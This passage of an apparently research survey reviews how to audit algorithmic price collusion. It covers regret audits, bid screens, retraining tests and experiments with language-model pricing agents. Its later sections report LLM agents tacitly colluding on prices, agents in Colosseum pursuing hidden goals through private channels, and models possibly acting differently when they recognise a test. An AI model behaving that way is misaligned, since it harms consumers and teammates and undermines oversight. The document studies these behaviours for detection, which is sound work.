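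The weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, can fail even when sellers have no private information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, construct a market in which one seller manipulates a rival that chooses prices by their average past profit. Both sellers charge more than the equilibrium price in a constant fraction of rounds and earn more than in any equilibrium, yet each seller's best-in-hindsight regret approaches zero. The rival can be manipulated because a price that was profitable earlier keeps a high average after conditions change. A learner with low calibrated regret keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it charged each price, so it detects the change sooner.

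When every seller's calibrated regret is close to zero, their prices approximate a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game. Prices may move together in such an equilibrium, as when all the hotels in a business district charge more on weekdays, but no seller could gain by replacing the price it has chosen. The audit's baseline is the set of these equilibria, which includes the static Nash outcome and, like it, assumes that rivals would not change their prices in response. If both firms in the market of Calvano and colleagues always charge 1.70, each has a calibrated regret of 0.017, which is the one-round gain from undercutting. The regret is the same whether the firms keep prices high because they fear retaliation or because they have never discovered that a lower price is more profitable.

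Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller with a bad algorithm will fail the audit. They argue that this does little harm, since good algorithms are readily available and a profit-seeking firm has no reason to use a bad one. The audit also judges only what happened, so a seller that tossed a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one would pass if the toss selected the competitive one.

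### What the auditor has to collect

An auditor sees what a seller sold at the price it charged, but not what it would have sold at other prices. The 2024 audit estimates those sales using the random variation in the seller's own prices. In every round, the seller's program logs its price, its sales and the probability it gave to each permitted price. If a price had a 5 percent chance, the auditor counts each sale at that price as 20 sales and counts zero for rounds with other prices. Over many rounds, the average of these counts approaches the average sales the seller would have made at that price.

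The 2024 version works only if the program has some chance of choosing each permitted price in every round. The 2025 version drops that requirement by making the assumption least favorable to the seller about prices the program never uses. Buyers do not purchase more when a price rises, so if a seller sometimes charges 2.50 but never 2.99, the auditor assumes that 2.99 would have sold as much as 2.50. If the seller never charges less than the unused price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought at that price. A seller therefore fails if its records contain too little information. If a program changes its probabilities slowly enough, the auditor can estimate them from the prices alone.

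The auditor then calculates regret at every cost in a plausible range, takes the lowest figure and adds an error margin. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is the target level of regret. With enough rounds, a seller whose worst-case regret is at most r at its true cost passes with probability 1 − α, and one whose worst-case regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with the same probability. Enough means

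T ≥ 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k·p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of prices, p̄ is the highest price and π is the smallest probability the program gives to any price it uses.

Suppose the seller in the example loses its private information. If it charges 0.60 in 90 percent of rounds and tries 0.30 and 0.66 in 5 percent each, its regret is about 0.003. If it mostly charges 0.66 instead, its regret is about 0.014. The formula requires about 814 million rounds to tell these two cases apart with r = 0.005 and a 5 percent error rate, even if the auditor knows the seller's cost. This is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer rounds might be enough. But Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is large and consider the audit better suited to online markets with very frequent sales. A landlord who lets each apartment once a year could not generate that much data.

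*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* favours testing programs on deployment data and legally protecting those that pass over banning all implicit information exchange. Such a ban would also catch programs that were competing properly.

### A high cost can excuse a high price

The cost range is the weakest part of the audit. A higher assumed cost makes a high price look more sensible, because the seller appears to lose less on each sale it misses. In the three-price example, calibrated regret is 0.013 at the true cost of 0.10 but 0.001 at an assumed cost of 0.30. Regret stays above zero because no single cost justifies both of the seller's prices. If the cost were high enough to justify the price of 0.66, the seller would lose money when it charged 0.30.

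An auditor finds no such contradiction in a program that settles on one price. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning programs without memory in the same market, with costs of 0.10 and 0.20, for a million rounds. In most of the 100 runs, the programs settled at 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would pass if the auditor considered 0.30 a plausible cost.

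This confusion of cost with conduct also affects estimates from market data. In this market, 0.60 is the best reply to 0.65 for a seller whose cost is about 0.26. The program used its true cost, which was lower, and still arrived at 0.60.

Hartline and colleagues compared these regret estimates with the threshold without adding the error margin. The programs explored in only 1 percent of rounds, and that exploration was spread over 19 prices, so the formula gives a margin of about 150 for a million rounds at a 5 percent error rate. The full pass rule includes this margin, so any seller with such records would fail it, even a competitive one.

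They suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable for the market, and note that the law could require third-party pricing software to log the costs its users enter. Either would narrow the range, but the verdict would then depend on the same cost evidence that an investigator would need to calculate the static Nash price. The audit would still have the advantage of not requiring a demand formula or knowledge of rivals' costs.

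### Inferring values instead of testing conduct

The audit adapts a method from *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015). Its original purpose was to estimate what a click is worth to advertisers who bid for places beside search results and pay when someone clicks. Economists usually infer this value by assuming that bids are in equilibrium. Nekipelov and colleagues assumed only that each advertiser had low best-in-hindsight regret, which allows for bidders who are still learning.

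Suppose an advertiser could have made one of three bids.

| Bid | Clicks per day | Payment per day |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | $4 |
| Actual | 10 | $10 |
| High | 14 | $18 |

If a click is worth v, the actual bid earns 10v − 10. It does at least as well as the high bid if v is at most $2, and at least as well as the low bid if v is at least $1.50. An advertiser with no regret must therefore value a click somewhere from $1.50 to $2. If its regret could be as high as $1 a day, the range widens to $1.25 to $2.25. Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all pairs of value and regret consistent with an advertiser's bids the rationalizable set.

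In data from Microsoft's search auctions, advertisers commonly bid as much as 40 percent below their estimated values. Some of each advertiser's listings had almost no regret, but a large share had regret well above zero, which suggests that the advertiser was still learning how to bid on those listings. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* reports that later versions of the method outperformed classical models on data from experiments with people and better predicted how bidders respond to a change in supply.

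The method needs no benchmark bid because it assumes that advertisers bid with low regret, which a collusion test would have to establish. If an advertiser valued a click at $2 but bid low under an agreement with its rivals, an investigator using the method would conclude that a click was worth at most $1.50 to it. Measuring regret requires a known value, and an investigator can't get that value from the same records by assuming regret is low.

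*Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (Hespanhol and Aswani, 2020) addresses a similar problem, in which a regulator observes prices and outside shocks to demand but not the sellers' demand formulas. The regulator chooses the formulas that bring the observed prices as close as possible to equilibrium, then tests whether the remaining gaps follow the pattern expected from sellers playing an approximate Nash equilibrium. The baseline is therefore the static equilibrium with room for error. The model leaves out production costs, which a regulator would have to add before interpreting a high price.

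### Screening bids in auctions

Sylvain Chassang, Kei Kawai, Jun Nakabayashi and Juan Ortner (2022) designed tests for procurement auctions, in which firms bid to supply something and the lowest bid wins. The tests check for bids that no competitive firm would make, whatever its costs and whatever it knew about its rivals.

Suppose a firm bids $100,000 in each of 100 auctions and wins 40, and the next-lowest bid in those 40 is always above $102,000. If the firm had bid $102,000 every time, it would have won the same 40 contracts and earned $80,000 more, whatever its costs were. A firm could miss such a gain once through bad luck, but a firm with accurate expectations would not miss it on average over many auctions.

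Chassang and his co-authors found a pattern of this kind in Japanese procurement auctions, where winning bids tended to have few losing bids close behind them. They showed that extreme forms of the pattern are inconsistent with competition under any assumption about firms' information. A cartel could produce the pattern if the firms that agreed to lose made bids well above the chosen winner's, to avoid winning by accident.

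Testing a price cut is less robust because the result depends on the firm's cost. If the firm would have won 60 auctions by bidding $99,000, the cut would have raised its profit only if its cost was below $97,000 per contract. To use this evidence, an investigator would have to rule out higher costs, as in a regret audit.

The screen allows costs to change from one auction to the next, whereas the audits by Hartline and his co-authors assume a fixed cost. But it needs every firm's bids, and it is limited to uniform percentage changes in all of a firm's bids. Outside auctions, the rules do not determine which firm wins each buyer, so the screen would also need assumptions about demand.

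The screen's baseline is built into its definition of competition. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* reports that Chassang and his co-authors count bidding as competitive if it is an equilibrium in which firms respond to current conditions but not to each other's past conduct. By this definition, a firm that keeps its bid high because a lower one would start a price war is not competitive. A learning agent that has not yet discovered it could win with higher bids is not competitive either. The firm in the example would profit from raising its isolated bids, so a program that bid this way through inexperience would fail the screen even though it saved the buyer money.

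Chassang and Ortner later suggested using the idea to prevent collusion as well as to detect it. A firm would have to attach a monitoring program to its pricing algorithm to ensure that the two together had low regret.

### Retraining one program

A program that can learn a scheme of rewards and punishments should also be able to learn to exploit one. Courthoud (2021) turned this idea into a test in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*. After two Q-learning programs had settled, Courthoud froze one and made the other explore again. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, the retrained program found a more profitable strategy. When the frozen rival instead always charged the static Nash price, retraining brought no improvement.

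Courthoud also applied the test to programs that could see only their own previous price. These programs sold closer substitutes than those in the 2020 study and chose among five prices, but they still settled much closer to the monopoly price than to the Nash price. When Courthoud forced one program to cut its price, its rival did not react. The program that had cut its price had in effect learned to punish itself, charging even less in the next round before returning to the high price.

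This behaviour can last because the programs explore less over time. Late in training, a program almost never tries two unusual prices in a row. When it tries a price cut, it earns a high profit, then a poor one from the low price it sets in the next round. The cut therefore looks unattractive, although a program that repeated it would do well. Retraining restores long runs of experiments, which expose the mistake.

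Whether such programs are colluding is debatable, and the retraining test cannot settle it. A rise in profit shows that the program's strategy was not its best reply to the frozen rival, which can result from either imperfect collusion or imperfect independent learning. In Wu and Zeevi's market, two sellers with correlated price experiments can both end up at a price of 2.083 without coordinating. If one seller learned afresh while the other stayed at 2.083, the first would settle at about 1.67 and raise its profit from 2.60 to 2.78 per round, so it would fail the test even though it had not colluded.

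Well-enforced collusion, however, would pass the test. If two patient firms hold a price of 1.70 in the 2020 market with a grim trigger, undercutting loses more profit than it gains, so a retrained program would not find a better strategy. Courthoud recognises that the method works because Q-learning programs do not reliably learn strategies that are optimal in every situation. Better algorithms could therefore make collusion harder to detect in this way.

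The experiment uses a baseline in its control case, where a rival fixed at the static Nash price represents competition. It therefore shows that the test can distinguish settled high-price programs from that ideal, but it does not show that the test can distinguish them from independent learners that overprice by mistake. A control group of such learners would be more informative.

Retraining a live program is also expensive, and every rival would have to stop learning in the meantime. Courthoud therefore tried a version that uses only one firm's own records. Whenever the program explored, it recorded a profit and the situation that followed. Courthoud used the latest record for each combination of situation and price to calculate a better strategy. When programs could see each other's prices, the new strategy consistently chose more competitive prices, but profits did not rise significantly,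 perhaps because the calculation relied too heavily on a few noisy records.

### The shape of a pricing strategy

Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose a test that ignores prices and profits. An auditor freezes the programs and records what each would charge in every possible situation. These responses form a strategy graph, with a point for each situation and an arrow to the situation that follows. Every path eventually reaches a resting point or a repeating cycle.

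With two firms, three prices and a memory of one round, there are nine possible situations. Under the simplest competitive strategy, all nine lead directly to both firms charging the static Nash price. Under a typical collusive strategy, a disturbance leads to a round of low prices before both firms return to the high price. This punishment round is a bottleneck. Seven of the other situations lead directly to it, and the firms can reach the high price only from the punishment round or by already charging the high price.

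Eschenbaum and Meylahn chose their measures by studying all 101 equilibria of this small game. They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs that chose among 15 prices in 225 situations, giving different groups discount factors from 0.10 to 0.95. The table shows how closely three measures tracked the collusion index, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feature of the graph | 101 equilibria | All 1,800 pairs | Discount factor 0.10 | Discount factor 0.95 |
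|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest bottleneck | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Direct routes to the resting point | −0.83 | −0.67 | 0.05 | −0.56 |
| Average length of the path back | 0.87 | 0.57 | −0.04 | 0.24 |

A correlation of 0.67 means the size of the bottleneck accounts for about 45 percent of the variation in the index. Some of that reflects differences in patience between the groups, since the average index rose from 0.20 at the lowest discount factor to 0.65 at the highest. Among the most patient programs, the bottleneck measure was still informative, but the length of the path back was much less informative.

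Another check pooled 500 pairs from the most patient group with 500 rematched pairs, whose average index was only 0.14. The correlation was 0.69 for bottlenecks and −0.60 for direct routes. This supports the method, although low profits after rematching can result from poor pricing as well as competition.

#### Where the benchmark returns

The graph measures need no benchmark price, but the collusion index used to validate them is zero at the static Nash profit. Any other fixed baseline would give the same correlations, because all the pairs compete in the same market, but it would change which pairs count as collusive. An auditor needs that classification to decide how large a bottleneck is suspicious. Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer no cutoff that applies across markets and say that their screen "is not a finding of collusion".

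The static Nash baseline also misses some collusive strategies. Eschenbaum and Meylahn classify each equilibrium of the small game by the price that most situations lead to, and 28 of the 101 count as competitive. But 27 of those 28 contain a permanent punishment, such as a grim trigger that protects the monopoly price. Under this grim trigger, firms that are charging the monopoly price keep charging it, while the other eight situations lead straight to the Nash price. The measures examine only the larger group of situations, so they cannot distinguish this strategy from competition, even if the firms have always charged the monopoly price.

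Q-learning programs rarely learned such strategies. In 97.7 percent of the 1,800 pairs, the programs ended training in the part of the graph that the measures cover. But a firm that wrote its pricing rule by hand could easily include a permanent punishment, and would have a reason to if it knew about the screen.

Collecting the answers may also be impractical. Two firms with 15 prices and a memory of one round face 225 situations, but three firms with a memory of two rounds face more than 11 million. Programs that keep learning or choose prices at random do not produce a fixed graph.

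Even a complete graph does not show whether the resting price is high. Two programs that normally charged 1.473, and punished each other by briefly charging less, could have the same graph as two that normally charged the monopoly price. In a related audit, Zhou (2026) labels each resting point with its price. This removes the ambiguity, but the auditor has to decide which prices are above the competitive level.

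## What is the right comparison for agents built on language models?

A Q-learning program learns about one market by trial and error. An agent built on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has already learned from an enormous body of text, including textbooks on competition, before it sets its first price. It takes its goal from a prompt, written in ordinary language, and small changes in wording can change its prices. Competing firms may use the same underlying model, and their agents may be able to send each other messages.

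An investigator constructing the non-collusive baseline must also either hold each of these features fixed or remove it. But some counterfactuals are easier to test with language-model agents, because an investigator who has the model and its logs can restart it at any point, change one sentence, and see what price it sets.

### How wording moves prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the market used by Calvano and colleagues for 300 rounds. Each agent saw its unit cost, recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round, but not the demand formula. Two versions of the prompt told each agent to explore different strategies and put long-run profit first. One added that the agent should not do anything that undermines profitability, and the other that charging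 less than the competitor usually leads to more sales.

Both prompts led to prices above the static Nash price of 1.473 in 21 sessions each. The profitability prompt produced much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.925, and profits close to the monopoly level. The undercutting prompt led to an average price of 1.69 and a collusion index of about 0.55. The sentence about undercutting gave the agents no new information, since agents with the profitability prompt answered yes in 20 out of 20 trials when Fish and colleagues asked them whether a lower price would sell more.

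In theory, sellers who are less patient should collude less. Fish and colleagues added an instruction to the undercutting prompt saying that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price barely changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689 without the instruction, but the agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. An investigator therefore could not have used this prompt to simulate impatient sellers.

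Fish and colleagues also restarted sessions at early rounds and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The next price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original session. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both replacements also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

This counterfactual is unusually clean because the model, the rival and the price history are all the same. However, it measures the effect on only one price. To find out where prices would have settled if neither agent had taken the risk of price wars into account, an investigator would have to rerun the whole session and decide what the agents could write in their notes.

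### Unequal sellers

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same market with a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model. Their prompts gave each agent a discount factor of 0.95 or 0. They ran each market ten times, ending a run when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The last column below shows what the collusion index would be if both sellers charged the average price.

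| Two sellers | Average price | Rise over static Nash price | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ignore the future | 1.47 | About 0% | 0 |
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 0.91 |
| One patient, one that ignores the future | 1.62 | 10% | 0.49 |
| Both patient, but one cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.36 |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers weaken collusion. But the remaining 7 percent in the last row may not involve coordination. In the run they describe, the seller that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60, and the other settled at 1.55, close to the 1.53 that would have earned it the most in a single round. The two sellers resemble the fixed seller and the learner in the dispute over collusion without threats. Keppo and colleagues did not test a market in which neither seller could see its rival's prices, which would have been a useful comparison.

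They also tested three, four and five patient sellers, and compared every price with 1.47, the static Nash price for two sellers. Under the same demand formula, the static Nash price falls as more sellers enter.

| Sellers | Average price | Static Nash price for that number | Rise over 1.47, as published | Rise over the correct static Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
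| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

With five sellers, prices are 15 percent above the correct baseline, although the published figures make them look nearly competitive. The 15 percent is an underestimate, because the five-seller figure averages only the lowest price in each run's final round. Prices still fall as sellers are added beyond the third, as Keppo and colleagues say.

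In a smaller check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price. The average fell to 2.00 when one seller ignored the future, and to 2.09 when one could not see its rival's prices. Keppo and colleagues interpret this as weaker collusion, but the sellers' profits suggest the opposite. If both sellers charged the average price in each case, the collusion index would rise from 0.14 for the original pair to 0.96 when one seller ignored the future and 0.83 when one could not see its rival's prices, because the original pair had priced too high to maximize their profits.

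### Markets that mix models

Giving sellers different software lowered prices in several experiments with simpler learners. Lee tested whether it also does so with language models in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). Four sellers used inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as each provider allowed. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, for 200 rounds per run. With four sellers, the static Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

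| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The GPT sellers had a negative index because prices in most of their markets drifted far above the monopoly price and drove customers away. An investigator who looked only at profits would have mistaken this pricing for competition.

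Mixing models had no consistent effect. Average Δ was 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the single-model markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Markets with one of each model came close to static Nash profits, while the combination of Gemini and Claude was the most collusive of all. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Lee's main test found no significant difference between any mix and the single-model markets for the models in it. The results therefore don't establish which combinations raise prices, but they do show that a mixed market can't be assumed to be competitive.

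Some of the high prices reflect training rather than interaction. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. Four Gemini sellers therefore charged the same price, far above the monopoly level, before seeing a rival's price. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, they stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half the profit expected under ordinary competition (the static Nash profit). In their notes, the sellers described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

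### Which prompt or model mix is neutral?

Telling agents not to collude is a poor choice of neutral prompt because it can push prices below what independent sellers would charge. When Keppo and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini, the average price of two patient sellers fell from 2.31 to 1.04, just above their unit cost of 1. Against a baseline of 1.04, two sellers charging the static Nash price would appear to be overcharging by 41 percent. Besides stopping coordination, the instruction kept the agents from using the market power that any independent seller of a differentiated product has.

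A prompt that mentions only profit isn't neutral either. Fish and colleagues' profitability prompt produced near-monopoly profits with GPT-4, but with the newer GPT-5.2 the average Δ was about 0.43, lower than the 0.55 GPT-4 reached with the undercutting prompt. An investigator who chose the prompt carefully but used a different model than the firms did could therefore estimate the wrong baseline.

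The most defensible baseline uses the prompt each firm would have written and the model it would have bought on its own. Determining these is the same problem as choosing exploration rates for simpler learners, but prompts may leave better evidence. A firm should have a copy of its prompt and may have earlier drafts. If the prompt contains a suspicious sentence, such as an instruction to follow a competitor's price increases, an investigator can delete it and rerun the agents. If it doesn't, the investigator could run the agents with a sample of prompts from comparable firms and report the range of resulting prices.

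Firms' incentives can narrow that range. When Fish and colleagues gave one seller the profitability prompt and the other the undercutting prompt, the second seller charged less and earned more. One could therefore assume that each firm chooses its prompt for profit, as Luo and colleagues did with trained Q-learning programs. The same approach could cover the choice of model, but providers change their models so often that any such estimate would soon be out of date.

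### Agents that can send messages

Messages can be direct evidence of an agreement. The forum post *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes an auction in which three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could message each other privately. All six were language models instructed to maximise profit. Sellers proposed minimum prices and took turns making the best offer. Another model scored the logs for anti-competitive conduct, and between 19 and 75 percent of games scored at least 7 out of 10, depending on the model being tested.

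These scores don't measure how much the messages changed prices. To estimate that, an experimenter would have to run the same auctions without the message channel and compare prices. The post includes games in which sellers could not message each other, but its excerpts from those games show sellers arranging trades with buyers.

*Colosseum* makes this kind of comparison for its cooperating teams, which divide up software tasks, schedule meetings or move patients and supplies between hospitals. If F is the team's score on its joint objective, the loss from collusion is

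loss = F(outcome in normal operation) − F(observed outcome)

The baseline is what the same agents achieve in normal operation, because even honest agents rarely find the best possible solution. For example, a team might normally score 90 out of a possible 100, but 84 when two members pursue a goal of their own. The loss is then 6 points. Comparing with the best possible score would give 16, because it would also count 10 points of ordinary mistakes.

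#### The weight on a hidden goal

To describe how far an agent has departed from its assignment, *Colosseum* uses a weight λ:

agent's objective = (1 − λ) × assigned goal + λ × hidden goal

At λ = 0 the agent pursues only the assigned goal, and at λ = 1 only the hidden one. Suppose plan A is worth 10 to the assigned goal and 2 to the hidden goal, while plan B is worth 8 to the assigned goal and 7 to the hidden one. The agent prefers B if 8(1 − λ) + 7λ exceeds 10(1 − λ) + 2λ, which happens when λ is above about 0.29.

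λ resembles κ, the weight a firm puts on a rival's profit. Both are 0 when agents behave as they should and increase with coordination. But a firm with κ = 1 still values its own profit fully, whereas an agent with λ = 1 ignores its assignment. Firms also raise suspicion by giving weight to a rival's interests, while team members do so by giving less weight to their teammates' interests.

The two weights also differ in how an investigator can measure them. κ compares two profits in the same currency, but λ depends on the units of the hidden goal. Doubling the hidden values in the example to 4 and 14 would lower the λ needed to choose plan B to about 0.17. To estimate λ, an investigator also has to know what the hidden goal is. Economists estimate κ from market data, whereas *Colosseum* uses prompts to make agents act as if they had a particular λ, then looks for signs of collusion in their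 messages and choices.

#### Adding a private channel

In the main experiment, two randomly chosen team members received a private channel in addition to the public one, with no suggestion that they use it to collude. The experiment covered 19 models and used the same ten random starting points with and without the channel. With the channel, a judge model's collusion score for the messages rose by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5. But the pair's advantage over its teammates, measured by how much each agent could have gained by choosing differently, did not detectably increase. It rose for 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected if the channel had no effect.

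The private channel therefore changed what agents wrote more reliably than what they did. A test based only on messages would have indicated more collusion than a test based on results. Neither test can separate the effect of secrecy from the benefit of having more room to communicate, as *Colosseum* acknowledges. Giving the same pair an extra channel that everyone could read would help separate them. The baseline of normal operation could also be too low if some agents were already coordinating against their teammates in public.

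### Similar choices without an agreement

Two firms that use the same model may make similar choices without contact. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, measured this in a simulated auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. They used 20 models from 19 developers, each with three prompts. After removing the part of each bid that visible features of the order could explain, they calculated how closely the remaining parts moved together.

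At a temperature of 0.3, which makes a model's output fairly predictable, the strictest method gave an average correlation of +0.053 between two agents using the same model and +0.0001 between agents using different models. At temperatures of 1.0 and above, the same-model correlation was indistinguishable from zero. A simpler method that accounted for only two features of each order gave higher correlations at a temperature of 0.3, +0.110 for the same model and +0.023 for different models, partly because all the agents were reacting to the features it left out.

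A correlation of 0.053 is small. In Wu and Zeevi's market, if two sellers' price experiments were correlated by that amount and neither could see the other's prices, the long-run price would be about 1.58 instead of the static Nash price of 1.56. But with enough bids, a test for zero correlation would detect even a correlation this small, though the firms might only have bought the same model.

Bidders that do not use language models can be much more closely correlated. Xu and colleagues studied 24 days of auctions on Ethereum, a blockchain where firms bid to have their block of transactions added next. Among pairs of bidders that did not appear to share an operator, the most correlated 5 percent had correlations above 0.81. That threshold fell to 0.50 after Xu and colleagues also removed pairs that bid at similar times.

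Zero correlation is therefore the wrong baseline. Correlations in an existing market aren't a clean baseline either, because some bidders may be colluding or secretly share an owner. For language-model agents, an investigator could estimate the baseline by running many separate pairs of agents with the firms' models, prompts and public information, but no shared memory or contact. As with the settings of simpler learners, the baseline should include the correlation from a shared model if each firm chose that model independently, but not if the firms agreed on it.

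### Would a rerun match deployment?

A language model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. *Colosseum* acknowledges that this could bias its results. It did not measure this directly, but used realistic, interactive tasks to reduce the risk. The pricing experiments vary in how artificial they look. Fish and colleagues ask the agent to help a user set prices, whereas Lee's prompt includes the words "the game lasts an unknown number of rounds".

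This bias could make a rerun look more or less competitive than the deployed agent. An agent that suspects a test might avoid conduct that looks illegal, but it might also recognise a textbook pricing game and recall that cooperation raises profits. Fish and colleagues suggest that published research and court cases about collusion could influence later models. They varied the currency scale so that their results did not depend on one set of numbers. Keppo and colleagues used unfamiliar costs and demand to check whether their model could calculate prices, but returned to the standard values for the main experiments.

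An investigator also needs the version of the model that the firm used. Lee collected data on two consecutive days and could not rule out that a provider had changed its model in between. For the combination of Gemini and GPT, average Δ was 0.05 on the first day and 0.65 on the second. This was the only one of the 11 combinations that differed significantly between days, so the difference may be chance, but using a stored copy of each model would have ruled out a model change as the cause.

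An investigator can first replay the deployed agent's logged inputs unchanged. If the replay does not reproduce the range of prices the firm charged, there is little reason to trust altered reruns to estimate what it would have charged without coordination. If it does, the investigator can change one element at a time. The prompt should stay as close as possible to the original, because added text can affect prices in more than one way. For example, a new sentence about antitrust law might lower prices by discouraging coordination, or by leading the agent to behave as if it were being tested.

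## How much does the verdict change with the baseline?

Investigators who agree on every price and sale can still disagree about collusion because they use different non-collusive baselines. The market of Calvano and colleagues shows how much their conclusions can differ. Suppose again that two firms with a unit cost of 1 both charge 1.70.

The overcharge is 15.4 percent and the collusion index Δ is 0.71 when the baseline is the static Nash price of 1.473. If independent learners would have charged 1.60, a hypothetical figure, the overcharge falls to 6.3 percent and Δ to 0.49. If they would have charged the observed price of 1.70, both are zero.

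Moving the baseline from 1.473 to 1.60 cuts the overcharge by more than half but Δ by less than a third, because a higher baseline shrinks the denominator of Δ as well as the numerator. If a baseline itself has an index of Δ_b when measured from the static Nash profit, then

new Δ = (old Δ − Δ_b) ÷ (1 − Δ_b)

We can use this formula to try baselines from experiments with Q-learning programs, assuming the results carry over to these two firms. The second and third rows below use averages from Eschenbaum and Meylahn, and the last two use the equilibria that Luo and colleagues found among separately trained programs.

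| Non-collusive baseline | Its own Δ, from static Nash | Δ of the firms charging 1.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Static Nash price (1.473) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Rematched programs | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Programs that barely value the future | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Hypothetical independent learners (1.60) | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Separately trained programs, less profitable equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Separately trained programs, more profitable equilibrium | 0.70 | 0.03 |

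The verdict hardly changes across the first three baselines, but it depends on which of the last two is used, even though both come from the same experiment.

### A mistake about costs

An investigator who is certain that static Nash pricing is the right baseline still needs the firms' costs to calculate it. The markup formula for this market links the cost to κ, the weight each firm puts on its rival's profit:

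p − c = μ/(1 − q − κq)

The recorded price is 1.70, each firm's recorded sales (q) are 0.435, and μ is still 0.25. With these values fixed, each assumed cost c implies a different κ and a different baseline.

| Assumed unit cost | Implied κ | Static Nash price | Overcharge | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.473 | 15.4% | 0.71 |
| 1.10 | 0.34 | 1.563 | 8.8% | 0.54 |
| 1.20 | 0.15 | 1.650 | 3.0% | 0.25 |
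| 1.258 | 0 | 1.700 | 0 | 0 |

An error of 10 percent in the cost estimate reduces the estimated overcharge by more than 40 percent, and an error of about 26 percent eliminates the finding of collusion. Unless demand changes, the investigator can't detect the mistake from prices and sales.

### Error rates across many markets

A competition authority that screens many markets also needs to know how often its flags are right. Suppose 5 percent of markets collude, and a test catches 80 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 markets, it flags 40 of the 50 that collude and about 48 of the 950 that don't, so about 46 percent of its flags are right. If a baseline set too low raises the false-positive rate to 20 percent, the test wrongly flags 190 markets, and about 17 percent of its flags are right.

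That second figure is slightly too pessimistic, because an authority using a lower baseline also catches more collusion. Suppose measured prices follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, centred on the true non-collusive price in markets without collusion and about 0.12 above it in colluding markets. If the authority's baseline is correct, flagging every market with a measured price more than about 0.08 above it gives the original error rates.

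| Baseline used | Colluding markets flagged (of 50) | Other markets flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 too high | 26 | 7 | 79% |
| Correct | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 0.04 too low | 47 | 189 | 20% |

An error of 0.04 is less than 3 percent of the static Nash price. If the authority used 1.473 as the baseline when independent learners would charge 1.60, it would flag about 81 percent of the markets without collusion.

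These calculations depend heavily on how common collusion is among the markets tested. If the authority tests only markets where a whistleblower or customer has complained, and half of those collude, a flag is right 94 percent of the time with a 5 percent false-positive rate and 80 percent of the time with a 20 percent rate. A poor baseline therefore reduces the reliability of a flag far more when the authority searches blindly than when it already has other evidence.

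Screens for bid rigging, in which firms secretly decide who will win a contract, face the same problem. *Public procurement cartels* (2026) reports that a machine-learning model correctly classified 97 percent of cases when its training and test data came from a single cartel, but 70 to 84 percent across different cartel types and countries. If 5 percent of tenders are collusive and a screen is equally accurate for collusive and competitive tenders, 22 percent of the tenders it flags would be collusive at 84 percent accuracy, compared with 63 percent at 97 percent accuracy.

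Part of the loss comes from baselines that differ between markets. Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, examined 13 markets in seven countries. Collusion changed the pattern of bids in a similar way in 12 of them, but the normal level of each bid statistic varied, even between markets in the same country. Their method, which links tenders that attract the same bidders, still averaged 84 percent accuracy when they moved it between 12 markets. It also classified 94 to 99 percent of Californian tenders as competitive. Earlier research had found no evidence of collusion there, so the false-positive rate was probably low.

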